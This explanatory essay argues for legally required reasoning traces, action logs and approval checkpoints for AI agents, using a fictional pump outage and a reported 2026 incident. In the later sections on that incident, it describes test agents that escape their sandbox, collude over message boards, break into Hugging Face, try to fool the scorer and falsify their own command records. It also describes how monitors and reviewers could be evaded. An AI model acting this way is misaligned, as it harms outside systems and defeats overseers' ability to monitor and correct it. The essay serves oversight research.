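# Mandatory reasoning traces, audit trails and checkpoints for AI agents that control real systems

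## What would an agent have to record, and where would it have to stop?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as running code, querying a database or sending commands to a machine. Under a proposed legal duty, anyone who gives an agent control of real systems would have to make its reasoning available (reasoning traces), keep a record of its actions that others can check (audit trails), and have it wait for approval at set points (checkpoints). The duty could fall on the developer, which builds the model or the agent, on the deployer, which uses it in its own operations, or on both.

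### How an agent works

Most agents run on the same simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model reads the prompt and generates text, which is either a reply to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies to the user. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

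The model never touches the files directly. Every action passes through ordinary software, which can record the action or hold it back regardless of what text the model produces, so logging and stopping an agent are fairly conventional engineering problems. Reasoning is different because it exists only as text that the model generates between calls.

The prompt contains much of what happened, but it is not a permanent record. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and continues from there. Anyone who wants the full history has to store it somewhere else.

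Unlike a chatbot, such a system has operational control, meaning it can change something outside the conversation. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives updating a customer database and making a payment as examples. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a study of a popular open-source agent, compares what happens when a chatbot and an agent misread the same request. The chatbot gives a poor answer, while the agent may delete data, alter records or send messages with the user's privileges, even when no attacker is involved.

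A chatbot's user decides whether to act on each answer, and so can catch a bad one before it has any effect. Agents act without waiting for that decision. In some business products, a new email or a database change can start the agent, and nobody is involved while it runs. The proposed duty would restore some of these human decisions and require a record of what the agent does without them.

### The three requirements

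A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out what to do. It can offer evidence about why the agent acted, but whether it truthfully reflects what produced the decision is a separate and harder question.

An action log is a machine-made record of each action the agent took, with its time, the permission that allowed it and its result.

A checkpoint is a point at which the agent must wait for a person or a separate system to approve an action before taking it. IMDA suggests placing checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, though exactly where they belong is much disputed.

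The audit trail is the protected record that links a request to the reasoning, actions, approvals and outcomes that followed.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes an "activity journal" for actions and a separate "decision journal" for reasoning. Human approval is a further mechanism, and its results go into the records. The paper's sample log comes from an agent that drafts customer emails. It shows the model generating a draft, a rule that requires approval "after email is generated", a pause, and then the human's response, which was to change the date of an event. The person at a checkpoint can therefore amend an action as well as approve or reject it.

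Products on the market at the end of 2025 met these requirements unevenly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. Ten provided detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twenty documented some way to pause or stop the agent. A stop button is weaker than a checkpoint because it works only if somebody is watching and presses it, whereas at a checkpoint the agent waits by default. Three developer tools stopped for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents did so only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. These counts cover only what companies had documented, and the products may do more.

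### An example: the standby pump

Suppose a water utility uses an agent to schedule the pumps at one of its stations. Pumps 1 and 2 do the pumping, while Pump 3 idles around the clock as a standby so that it can take over within seconds if either of them fails. The station's electricity bill is $90,000 a month, and the operations manager tells the agent to cut it by 5%, or $4,500.

Moving some of the pumping to the night, when power is cheaper, saves $3,420. The agent still has to find $1,080. Pump 3 draws 10 kilowatts while idling, so it uses 7,200 kilowatt-hours over a 30-day month, which costs exactly $1,080 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The agent proposes to switch it off. The utility's rules require a supervisor to approve this, and the supervisor does. The episode leaves the following records.

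| | Reasoning trace | Approval request | Action log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by | The model, while working | The agent, for the shift supervisor | The control software, automatically |
| Time | Tuesday, 14:04:31 | Tuesday, 14:04:58 | Tuesday, 14:05:12 |
| Content | "Night pumping saves $3,420. Need $1,080 more. Pump 3 idles at 10 kW and has not had to step in for 94 days. Off saves $1,080. Pump 1 is out on Thursday for a new bearing, but demand is low, so Pump 2 should cope alone. Propose switching off Pump 3." | "Switch off standby Pump 3? Saves $1,080 a month. Not needed in 94 days. Can restart later." Response: shift supervisor approved at 14:05:10, approval no. 212. | Agent: pump scheduler. Command: Pump 3 off. Permission: pump control, from operations manager. Approval: no. 212. Result: Pump 3 stopped at 14:05:40. |

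On Thursday, Pump 2 trips while Pump 1 is dismantled in the workshop. Pump 3 takes forty minutes to start from cold, and the upper part of the town has no water until it is running. An investigator arrives on Friday.

Only the log establishes that Pump 3 stopped, when it stopped and who authorized it. The trace ends with a proposal, so on its own it doesn't prove that anything happened. A model can write one plan and then issue a different command, and a pump controller can reject a command or fail to carry it out.

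Only the approval request shows what the supervisor knew, and it doesn't mention the work on Pump 1. From the log alone, "approval no. 212" would have looked like informed consent. The supervisor took twelve seconds over the request, but reading its four sentences for longer would not have revealed the danger.

The trace shows that the model had information about the maintenance job before it sent the command, and dismissed it in its working text. That is the most important fact for preventing a repeat. With only the other two records, the investigator could reasonably guess that the agent had no access to the maintenance schedule and recommend connecting it to one, which would fix nothing. The better remedy is a rule against switching off a standby pump while another pump is out of service, and the investigator probably wouldn't arrive at it without the trace.

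### Reconstructing actions and understanding them

The three records also differ in what a reader must do to use them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) distinguish auditability from legibility in a report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. Auditability means authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, while legibility means the people concerned can understand it, including the planning, the choice of tools and the steps in between.

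An agent can have either property without the other. A year of the pump scheduler's log might contain hundreds of thousands of accurate entries, from which an engineer could replay every command. The log would be auditable but nearly useless to a town councillor asking why the taps ran dry. The councillor could follow a fluent paragraph about saving electricity, but no one could use it to check that the pumps did what it describes.

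For auditability, Bengio and colleagues say a developer should log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as its reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on a decision. For legibility, they also call for an interface that combines plan summaries, tool records and signs of compliance with policy into an account a reviewer can follow. Storing a reasoning trace therefore doesn't by itself make an agent legible. A duty to provide only records or only explanations would secure one property and leave the other to chance. Making the records complete and hard to alter is a separate design problem.

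### Three texts that pass for reasoning

The table shows a raw trace, which is the model's unedited working text. The utility in the example would probably never see it, because companies that sell access to their models mostly return something else.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models they have to request it. On several of those models, a request to reproduce the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning of its hosted models and provides a summary on request. Both companies return the reasoning in encrypted form so that the customer can send it back with the next call and the model can continue from it. The utility could store the encrypted text, but only the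 provider could decrypt it.

Raw traces are available from some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), a guide to one such family, describes how to pass on the raw text and a summary in separate fields. It advises against showing end users the raw text, which may contain harmful material or reveal the deployer's confidential instructions. It recommends showing them a summary instead, written by a model that also blocks harmful content. This is a sensible precaution for a chat product, but an investigator given only the summary would not see what the second model left out.

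In the pump case, a provider's summary might read, "Comparing ways to lower energy costs, including reduced use of the standby pump." That sentence is true but leaves out Pump 1. Some of the visible reasoning that Staufer and colleagues counted probably consists of summaries like this, since nearly all the agents in their index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

A self-explanation is even further from the trace. It is the account an agent gives when asked for its reasons, usually afterwards. Suppose the manager asks on Friday why Pump 3 was off, and the agent replies that the pump had been idle for 94 days and that forecast demand was low. The model generates this answer on Friday from whatever text is then in its prompt, which may not include its reasoning from Tuesday. OpenAI says that, by default, its models from before GPT-5.6 don't carry reasoning from earlier turns into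 the next one. Under that default, a model asked to explain an action produces a plausible reason without access to the text that preceded the action. A law that required an agent to "explain its decisions" could end up collecting only answers like this.

### Two meanings of "checkpoint"

The word "checkpoint" is also ambiguous, because programmers have long used it for a saved copy of a program's state. Bengio and colleagues use it in both senses. They write of "approval checkpoints" under human oversight and of "memory checkpoints that enable rollback" in their advice on keeping a running agent within bounds. Rollback means returning a system to a saved earlier state after a harmful action.

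LangChain, whose software many developers use to build agents, uses "checkpoint" to mean a saved copy of the agent's state. Its software saves one after every step, so a simple run of two steps produces four checkpoints without a person approving anything. LangChain calls the point where the agent waits for a human an "interrupt". An agent can wait overnight for an answer only if the software has saved its state. If the reviewer rejects the action, the run can resume, with corrections, from the snapshot taken before it, as LangChain's *Time travel* describes. But if a statute required "checkpoints" without defining the term, companies could comply by saving snapshots and never asking anyone for approval. From here on, "checkpoint" means only a stop for human approval.

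Saved states are also a poor substitute for such a stop, because they cover only part of what an agent changes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every user request creates a snapshot that the user can later restore. Anthropic warns that rewinding restores files the agent changed with its editing tools, but not files it changed by running shell commands. Going back can also cause new harm. LangChain notes that when a developer replays a run from an old snapshot, the later steps execute again, including any requests to outside systems. At the water utility, restoring the agent to its state at 14:04 on Tuesday would remove the plan from its working memory, but pump 3 would stay off until somebody sent a new command, and would then take forty minutes to start.

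## Why make this a legal duty?

The water utility could keep all of these records, and have a supervisor approve every pump command, without any law telling it to. The case for compelling it rests on four premises:

1. Agents act faster than people can watch them, and some of their actions are irreversible.
2. The outcome of an action often does not show why the agent took it or who is answerable for it.
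3. Operators record too little when the harm falls on other people.
4. Records and stops cost little compared with the harm they help to avert.

If all of this is true, operators will keep too few records and build in too few checkpoints unless the law requires more. But the premises fit some agents better than others, and they support logs, traces and checkpoints to different degrees.

### Where the proposal came from

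The idea began with robots. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry a recorder, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that continuously stores sensor readings and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public probably wouldn't trust robots without it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) took up the proposal for robots with an "ethical governor", a component that applies ethical rules to the robot's choices. If the recorder stored the governor's successive states, an investigator could find out exactly why the robot chose wrongly. It was still undecided which data to keep, for how long and with what privacy protection. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield, who was by then programming a recorder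 himself, recalled the original case as covering all robots "(and AIs)".

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* brought the three parts together for agents built on language models. It suggested that users approve actions too important to delegate, see the agent's reasoning, and get a ledger of what it did. These were suggestions to industry, and the paper raised only as an open question whether deployers should be required to show users an agent's "internal monologue".

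In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) considered the needs of regulators and investigators as well as those of users. They compared agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and noted that a regulator might require a complete log from an agent in a high-risk setting. They did not recommend adopting these measures immediately, because they wanted more research on the harm the measures could do, especially to privacy.

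By 2026 the calls were more urgent. After a summer of reports that several developers' agents had broken into outside computer systems, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argued in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents for power grids, vehicles and robots, supercomputers and communication networks. They found that vehicle software already faces traceability rules while the other fields have no equivalent, and predicted that the first audit-trail requirement to span these fields would probably come only after an incident forced it. They advised engineers to build the standards "before regulators do", which is not necessarily a call for a statute.

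The prediction fits the history of drug regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the United States began requiring approval of new drugs before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed that aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

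### Testing the premises

The claim about speed is easy to accept because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before a human notices. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a study of critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, adds that security in sectors such as energy and water has long been based on the assumption that decisions happen at a human pace.

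Speed alone is a weak reason to require these records. A payroll program also moves money faster than anyone can watch, yet nobody wants a reasoning trace from it, because engineers can read and test its steps before it runs. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so some of the checking that used to happen before deployment has to happen during the work or afterwards.

Irreversibility is a narrower reason for a legal duty, because much of what agents do, such as drafting text or editing files that have saved versions, takes seconds to reverse. OpenAI's example of a decision too important to delegate is a large, irreversible financial transaction, and few agents make many of those. Other harms emerge too slowly for any checkpoint to catch. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, hires some and then assesses their work. Bias might become visible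 only across many companies' hiring, with no single decision seeming worth interrupting. A log would help reveal such bias if someone kept it for longer than the agent was in use.

The second premise is that outcomes alone don't show enough about what caused them. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine an elderly woman lying on the floor of her home while her care robot wanders about aimlessly. The scene is consistent with the robot having caused the fall, made matters worse or merely failed to call for help. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out which happened. The premise is therefore strong when the aim is to discover causes.

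Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that no single party controls every step leading to an agent's harmful act, so the failure is "everyone's and no one's". This argument is weaker as a claim about who is answerable, because they also observe that when an agent deletes a live system, some human defined its permissions and some human authorised its deployment. The law could name one of these people as answerable in advance. According to Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks they hand to agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly advises organisations to assign accountability to roles beforehand, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor after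 a failure.

This requires a log that shows whose agent acted and on whose authority, but not knowledge of what the agent was "thinking". Keeping such a log becomes difficult when agents from several companies work together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that existing audit models assume one application and one transaction.

It is harder to establish that operators record too little. Operators need logs to fix faults, and as Neely notes, a business in a dispute has to show who authorized what. But records that help an operator may be no use to an outsider. US credit law entitles a rejected applicant to the principal reasons for the decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a study of agents in regulated finance, found that most agent frameworks produced logs adequate for debugging, but without extra software, none produced a record of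 each decision that could meet this obligation. Al-Refai and colleagues rated 14 works on AI for power grids and gave only one a strong mark for auditability, though many of the 14 are research systems or reviews and so are weak evidence of what grid operators do.

Competition may widen the gap. OpenAI warns that using the same model to check all of an agent's output could double the computing cost, which would tempt deployers to cut monitoring and undercut their rivals. Some customers also want less logging. Chan and colleagues list providers that offer business clients a service with no logs of inputs or outputs to guarantee confidentiality. This is a legitimate reason, so a thin record is not always evidence of neglect. Together, this evidence shows gaps in particular fields, but not how large the general shortfall is.

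The three parts differ sharply in cost. A basic action log is cheap because ordinary software already handles every tool call. A log that would satisfy a court costs more, but there is limited evidence on how much more. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, measured its overhead mainly on synthetic workloads, with five real traces from a coding agent as a check. Logging can also reduce privacy, since a detailed record of what someone's agent does may amount to a record of what that person does. Reasoning traces already exist as text, so storing them is cheap, but many developers would have to release something they now withhold.

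Checkpoints are the most burdensome part because they take up people's time. If an agent made 300 tool calls and a supervisor spent twelve seconds on each, as in the pump example, approvals would take an hour. If only three were hard to reverse and the agent stopped only for those, approvals would take 36 seconds. A duty to stop is therefore workable if it covers few actions, but probably not if it covers all of them.

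### What older recorders store, and why

Lawmakers have required recorders in fast or dangerous systems before. In June 1960 an airliner crashed into the sea near Mackay, Queensland, killing all 29 people on board. The inquiry could not establish the cause and recommended that airliners carry recorders. Australia then became the first country to make cockpit voice recorders compulsory. Today's large airliners carry a voice recorder, which captures speech and other sounds in the cockpit, and a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. Winfield and colleagues put the data recorder's capacity at 17 to 25 hours.

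In financial markets, the evidence was spread across too many places. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another's orders. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their full account. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail that would track each order from its origin, through any changes, to its execution or cancellation. The EU's MiFID II directive requires high-frequency trading firms to keep accurate, chronological records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, and to give them to the regulator on request.

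Investigators need to know whether the driver or the automated system was in control of an automated car. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that can steer themselves within a motorway lane, requires a data storage system that logs when the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Event data recorders in cars serve a different purpose and keep only about 30 seconds of data around a crash, according to Winfield and colleagues.

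An accident with an agent can raise all of these difficulties at once, so the precedents are useful, but they only support requiring an action log. MiFID II requires firms to record their orders, and UN Regulation No. 157 requires a record of the moment of handover. Neither recording rule requires an account of the machine's reasons, and a recorder does not make an aircraft, a trading program or a car wait for anyone's approval. Compulsory reasoning traces and checkpoints therefore need a separate justification.

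### Where the comparison with flight recorders fails

A flight data recorder stores instrument readings, which do not depend on what the pilot believed or said. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) notes that investigators can compare this independent evidence with what pilots said over the radio to distinguish what was said from what was done. By that comparison, an AI agent's action log corresponds to the flight recorder, and its reasoning trace is closer to the radio call because it is text produced by the system under investigation.

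The cockpit voice recorder is perhaps a fairer comparison for a reasoning trace. It also records the words of the people whose conduct is in question, but investigators still find it valuable because they can check those words against the instrument readings. A trace may deserve similar treatment, as an account to compare with the log.

A robot with an ethical governor would avoid this problem, because its recorder would store the states of the component that made the decision. A language model has no such separate component. Its internal states are large arrays of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret, and its reasoning trace is not a copy of them. The promise that an investigator would learn "exactly why" a robot chose wrongly therefore does not apply to AI agents built on language models.

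Winfield and colleagues also explain that aviation investigators may use the information they gather after a major accident only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims, so that people will speak openly. Advocates of records for agents usually want them both for improving safety and for assigning blame. If a candid trace can make a developer lose a lawsuit, the developer has a reason to train models that write less candid ones. A rule that kept traces out of court would remove this incentive, but it would also withhold the best evidence from the people harmed.

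### Would liability be enough?

A simpler policy would let operators keep whatever records they like and make them pay for any harm. An operator that always paid in full would have good reason to adopt worthwhile records and checkpoints, and no regulator would need to guess which ones those were. Courts may be ready to hold operators liable. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

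However, the person injured by a false search summary can see it. When an agent acts inside a company's systems, the defendant holds the evidence. Suppose an outage at the water utility would cost the town $1 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year. For $3,000 a year, good records and the safety rules the utility would learn from them would halve that chance. That would avert $5,000 of expected harm a year, so they are worth having.

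Now suppose the residents could prove their case only half the time without the records, and every time with them. Without records, the utility expects to pay 1% × 50% × $1 million, or $5,000 a year. With them, it expects to pay 0.5% × 100% × $1 million, which is also $5,000. It would spend $3,000 on records without reducing its expected payout, so under liability alone it would be better off not keeping them.

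Courts could fix this by presuming fault whenever records are missing. The utility would then expect to pay $10,000 a year without records and $5,000 with them, so the $3,000 would be worth spending. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive contained presumptions to help claimants, but it has been withdrawn, as Medsker and Virmani note. A revised EU law on defective products, which applies from December 2026, has a related rule for defendants who fail to disclose evidence. Such a presumption is a strong alternative to direct regulation, but it is in effect a duty to keep records, which courts enforce after the harm.

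Even a perfect presumption would not work on a firm that cannot pay. In a 1984 analysis of liability and safety regulation, the economist Steven Shavell gave two reasons to regulate, that some injurers lack the money to pay and that some escape suit. He also held that liability works better where firms understand their own risks better than the regulator does, as operators of most agents probably do. The law should therefore guarantee a minimum of evidence and leave liability to influence how operators design everything else. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) similarly describes the EU's logging rule as raising the floor on what an investigator can expect to find.

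### Records that prevent nothing, or reassure too much

Some critics object that a record does not prevent harm. That was true of the pump accident, where the log was accurate but the town still lost its water, and only a checkpoint could have helped. Records can help prevent later accidents if somebody investigates and changes something. This benefit could be unusually large with agents, because thousands of companies may run the same model, and a fault found in one investigation may affect them all. But learning from accidents is a poor strategy when a single accident would be catastrophic, so records should not be accepted as a substitute for checkpoints.

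More troublingly, the duty might give false assurance. A regulator may see a full archive that nobody reads and conclude that the agent is under control. A supervisor may approve a request because the reasoning beside it sounds careful. OpenAI warned in 2023 that models do not always rely on their written reasoning, and that trusting it could give users a false sense of security. The best reply is to make the duty include tests of whether the records work. An examiner could pick an old action at random and ask the operator to reconstruct it, or slip a dangerous request into a supervisor's queue and see whether the supervisor approves it. Al-Refai and colleagues want developers to report measures such as the completeness of audits and how people use their power to override an agent as rigorously as they report task success.

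### Grading the duty

The objection that the duty would burden harmless agents and small firms applies to uniform rules, which safety engineering seldom uses. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and none for software whose failure would not affect safety. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that the information an agent's operator must collect should increase with the risk. OpenAI's paper offers a useful principle for choosing between logging an action and stopping for approval, which is that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

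A graded duty along these lines might look like this:

| What the agent can do | Example | Action log | Reasoning trace | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and draft only | Summarises meeting notes | Optional | Optional | None |
| Make changes that are easy to reverse | Edits files with saved versions | Basic | Optional | None |
| Make changes that are costly to reverse or affect outsiders | Issues refunds | Full and protected | Kept for a fixed period | Above a set limit |
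| Take irreversible or dangerous actions | Switches off pumps | Full and protected | Kept for investigators | Before each such action |

A graded duty removes most of the burden on harmless agents. It helps small firms less, because a two-person company can run an agent that moves millions of dollars, and the people whose money it moves need protection whatever the company's size. Such a firm can, however, lower its grade by giving the agent less power. Thapa and colleagues call this bounded deployment, in which the operator restricts the agent's permissions and connections and adds rollback paths and human approval. Neely describes a product from the software company ServiceNow that puts limits outside the model. In a demonstration, an agent authorized to issue refunds under $25 handled an $18 refund. A graded duty would reward operators for setting such limits, and the limits may prevent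 more harm than the records do.

Grading also partly answers the complaint that records prevent nothing, because it concentrates checkpoints on the actions where prevention matters most. It does not settle the argument about liability, although the lower grades could reasonably be left to the courts. It does not reduce false assurance and may make it worse, because an agent that has met the top grade's requirements will look safer than one that has met none, even if nobody reads its records.

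The grades are also only as good as the judgments behind them. A hundred refunds of $18 total $1,800, though each is under a $25 limit, so limits have to apply to running totals as well as single actions. OpenAI points out that an agent could use a seemingly harmless email to persuade a person to take an action forbidden to the agent. Reversibility also depends on facts that the software may not contain. The request to switch off Pump 3 was accurately marked "Can restart later", but a grader who did not know that restarting took forty minutes might have classed the command as needing no approval.

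## What did the records show in recent incidents?

The pump accident is fictional, but agents caused enough real incidents in 2026 to test the argument. The important facts about each incident are what the systems recorded, who read the records and when, and whether the agent had to pass a checkpoint before acting. Most of these agents were being tested by the companies that built them, so they differ from an agent working at a utility. But developers have the raw reasoning traces that deployers seldom get, so if developers didn't use their records, deployers would probably make no better use of theirs.

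### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string. OpenAI ran the agents in closed environments intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's testing. Many agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials and some internal data there, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent,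 and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, which gives these dates:

| Date (2026) | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others soon found it and added their own. | OpenAI reports no response. |
| About 26 May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet against the rules. | An internal team noticed some of this. Agents continued into June. |
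| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic knocked the package service offline, which triggered another alert. | Responders found that agents had administrator control. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. |
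| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board, reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI. | Responders traced it to ExploitGym. |
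| 20–21 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. | It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. |

OpenAI had records, but what some staff learned did not reach the people with the authority to act on it. Staff saw part of the activity in late May, late June and early July, and each time the agents either carried on or soon started again. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. The break-in began two weeks after the alert.

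The repair in early July also didn't address the agents' behavior. Responders closed the security hole, but the research model had been in training while the first board was in use, and its agents built another board within three days of the rebuild. When OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning traces from training, it found that agents had probed off-limits infrastructure increasingly often over one training run and were sometimes rewarded for it. Those traces existed before the break-in, so someone reading them in June could have seen the pattern developing, while the security alerts showed only separate events.

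The 27 June decision is the most instructive entry in the table because people read the system's alarm and let the run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words, and none of its employees' reasoning either. The missing employee reasoning may matter more. In the pump example, the approval request recorded what the supervisor knew when he said yes. Here, the public knows what the on-call staff advised but not what they knew or why they thought it was safe, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff needed better information, clearer rules or more authority. An audit trail that covers only the agent would leave the same gap.

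Records helped establish who was responsible. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's first announcement described "tens of thousands of automated actions" but did not name OpenAI as their source. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders sent Hugging Face the credentials they had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have made the match as firmly from its own logs alone, which is a good reason to have compatible logs on both sides of an agent's actions.

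### What the reasoning traces added

OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days, two from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and the contents of the message board. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

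The traces show that agents often knew they were exceeding their authority. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but carried on after reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few agents held back, including one that refused to join an attack it recognised as malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would mean manipulating a real person. Such doubts rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

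Anyone who read one of these passages on 11 July would have had strong grounds to stop the run. The investigation that found them did not begin until after 29 July, when the researchers and OpenAI agreed on its terms.

The traces also changed the explanation of the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classed about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer, the program that marks the test, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. The actions alone had suggested that the motive was to steal the answers to the test, which is how Fortune described it the day after OpenAI's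 disclosure.

Hundreds of agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer read their transcripts, and they tried to deceive it.

Hiding the answers better might have been enough to prevent the incident if the agents mainly wanted the answers, but if they were trying to make an impossible task look solved, it makes more sense to remove impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the things to understand about the incident. The evidence on motives is fairly weak because an AI model did the classifying, the researchers had no time to check it carefully, and an agent's written reason may not be its real one.

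The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the order of events. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own commands. The known falsifications were all small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs or runs, and an investigator would need to know which before relying on either.

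### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI deliberately switched off some of its protections for these tests to measure what the models could do without them. It says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the activity. One of these safeguards, an optional "auto-review" mode in its coding agent Codex, works much like a checkpoint. A second model examines any command that needs elevated permission before it runs, and either blocks a risky command or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI ran this reviewer over transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. In a separate experiment, giving the agents Codex's standard instructions and software cut their tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level.

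These results are encouraging but preliminary, and they come from the company whose safeguards are in question. Wijk and colleagues did not assess them, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope. A known attack is also easier for a reviewer to catch than a new one, and blocking "most" dangerous commands may not be enough when agents cooperate. If the reviewer blocks 90% of dangerous commands and 700 agents each try one, 70 agents get through, and every other agent can use what they find by reading a shared message board.

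Some agents had learned to make a transcript display one command while a different one ran. A reviewer that saw only the displayed command could approve a harmless command and let a harmful one run. The reviewer would have had a better chance of catching the agents earlier, because their transcripts showed them preparing to do this.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Monitors are separate systems, often models themselves, that read an agent's actions or reasoning and raise alarms. Before the incident, OpenAI had used them to read reasoning mainly on its staff's coding agents, and much less on research runs like this one. The claim is plausible given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, though OpenAI improved its detection after it knew what to look for. It is unclear how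 long models will keep writing so openly.

An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody acted on it. On 27 June the staff had an alert a full two weeks ahead and left the run going. The most important of OpenAI's changes may therefore be the new rules for people:

- OpenAI aims to extend reasoning monitors to every workload in which a model has tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.
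- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.
- A new protocol will set out which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop a run.

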